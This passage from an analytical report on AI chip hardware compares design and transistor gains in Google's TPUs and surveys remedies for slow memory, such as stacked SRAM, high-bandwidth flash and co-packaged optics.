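On this estimate, design contributed more than transistors did, so the TPU is an exception to the pattern in energy efficiency. But if better transistors had cut energy use fivefold instead of threefold, design would account for a factor of only about 3. These are also peak figures, and Ironwood's useful work per watt seems to have risen less than its peak performance per watt.

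The TPU does worse when measured by area, as mining chips were. *Defying Moore*'s figures imply that moving from 16 to 3 nanometres allows about 23 times as much arithmetic per square millimetre, because the transistors are both smaller and faster. If Ironwood uses a 3-nanometre process and has twice TPU v2's silicon area, its BF16 peak per square millimetre is about 25 times TPU v2's, and almost all of that gain came from the transistors rather than the design. Google's paper gives neither the process nor the area, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that Google's designers made the arithmetic much more efficient while doing little to pack it more densely.

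The wall therefore limits fixed calculations more than neural networks, because neural network developers keep changing the calculation, for example by using numbers with fewer bits and choosing models that fit the chip. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last process, and TSMC has since moved to 2 nanometres. Even so, a 4.9-fold gain from design over eight years is only 22% a year. If transistors, power and number formats all stopped improving, design gains at that pace would be much smaller than the 1.6-fold yearly gain developers have had.

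*Defying Moore* makes nearly the opposite argument, that newer transistors matter less than people think. For a transformer-like workload, it assumes that arithmetic takes 64% of the time, memory traffic 26% and short delays 10%. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up the arithmetic 14.5-fold and the delays about 2.6-fold, but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged:

speedup = 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

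The calculation shows how much computing power slow memory can waste. But it understates the gain from a new chip generation, because chipmakers usually add faster HBM too. Mining needs very little memory, which helps explain why Fuchs and Wentzlaff found transistors so important there.

### Candidate remedies

Stacking SRAM on top of a processor is the option closest to use in training chips. AMD has sold server CPUs with stacked SRAM since 2022, and TSMC's expansion plans include its stacking process, SoIC (Shilov, 2026, *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*). The main obstacle is heat. *MemExplorer* (2026) notes that extra layers concentrate more power in the same area, which is already difficult to cool on a 1,200-watt chip.

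Building both layers of a memory cell on one die is much further off. In *A Process-Aware Hybrid Si/IGO Monolithic-3D 6T SRAM with BEOL Pass-Gates*, Wang, Jang and colleagues (2026) simulated moving two of a cell's six transistors into the wiring layers above, which made the cell 25% smaller. DRAM makers are also working on stacking cells within a die. Dayo and colleagues say this could store more in the same area, but that the cost is still unknown.

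High-bandwidth flash would stack the kind of memory used in solid-state drives. It holds much more than HBM, but *MemExplorer* puts its idle power at about four times HBM's and its energy per bit at about twice. It could suit inference, where the weights rarely change, but training would wear it out. A run on 17 trillion tokens, in batches of 16 million tokens, updates every weight about a million times, and even durable flash survives only around 100,000 writes.

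Computing inside the memory avoids moving the data. Patel and Singh consider it the most promising near-term answer to slow memory, as an addition to ordinary accelerators. But it would help pre-training very little. The weight update is the step most likely to benefit, because it does few operations per byte, but for a trillion-parameter model an Ironwood pod could read and write all the data for the update in about half a millisecond, while the whole training step takes about 11 seconds with a batch of 16 million tokens. Decode during reinforcement learning would benefit much more.

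Optical links already connect racks in Google's pods and Huawei's CloudMatrix. The next step is to put the optical parts inside the chip's package, so that electrical signals travel only millimetres before being converted to light. In 2025, Nvidia announced network switches built this way. Doing the same for accelerators could give thousands of chips the fast links in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's third scenario. It would achieve only part of that scenario's reduction in latency, because starting each calculation on the chip also takes time. It would also increase demand for optical components, which Broadcom already finds scarce.

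Patel and Singh judge that using light for the arithmetic itself isn't ready for production at the scale of frontier models. A chip team that starts work in early 2027 will probably deploy its product in 2029 or 2030. A new technology has to be nearly ready for mass production when the team chooses the architecture, so stacked SRAM and packaged optics have a much better chance of being included than computing with light.
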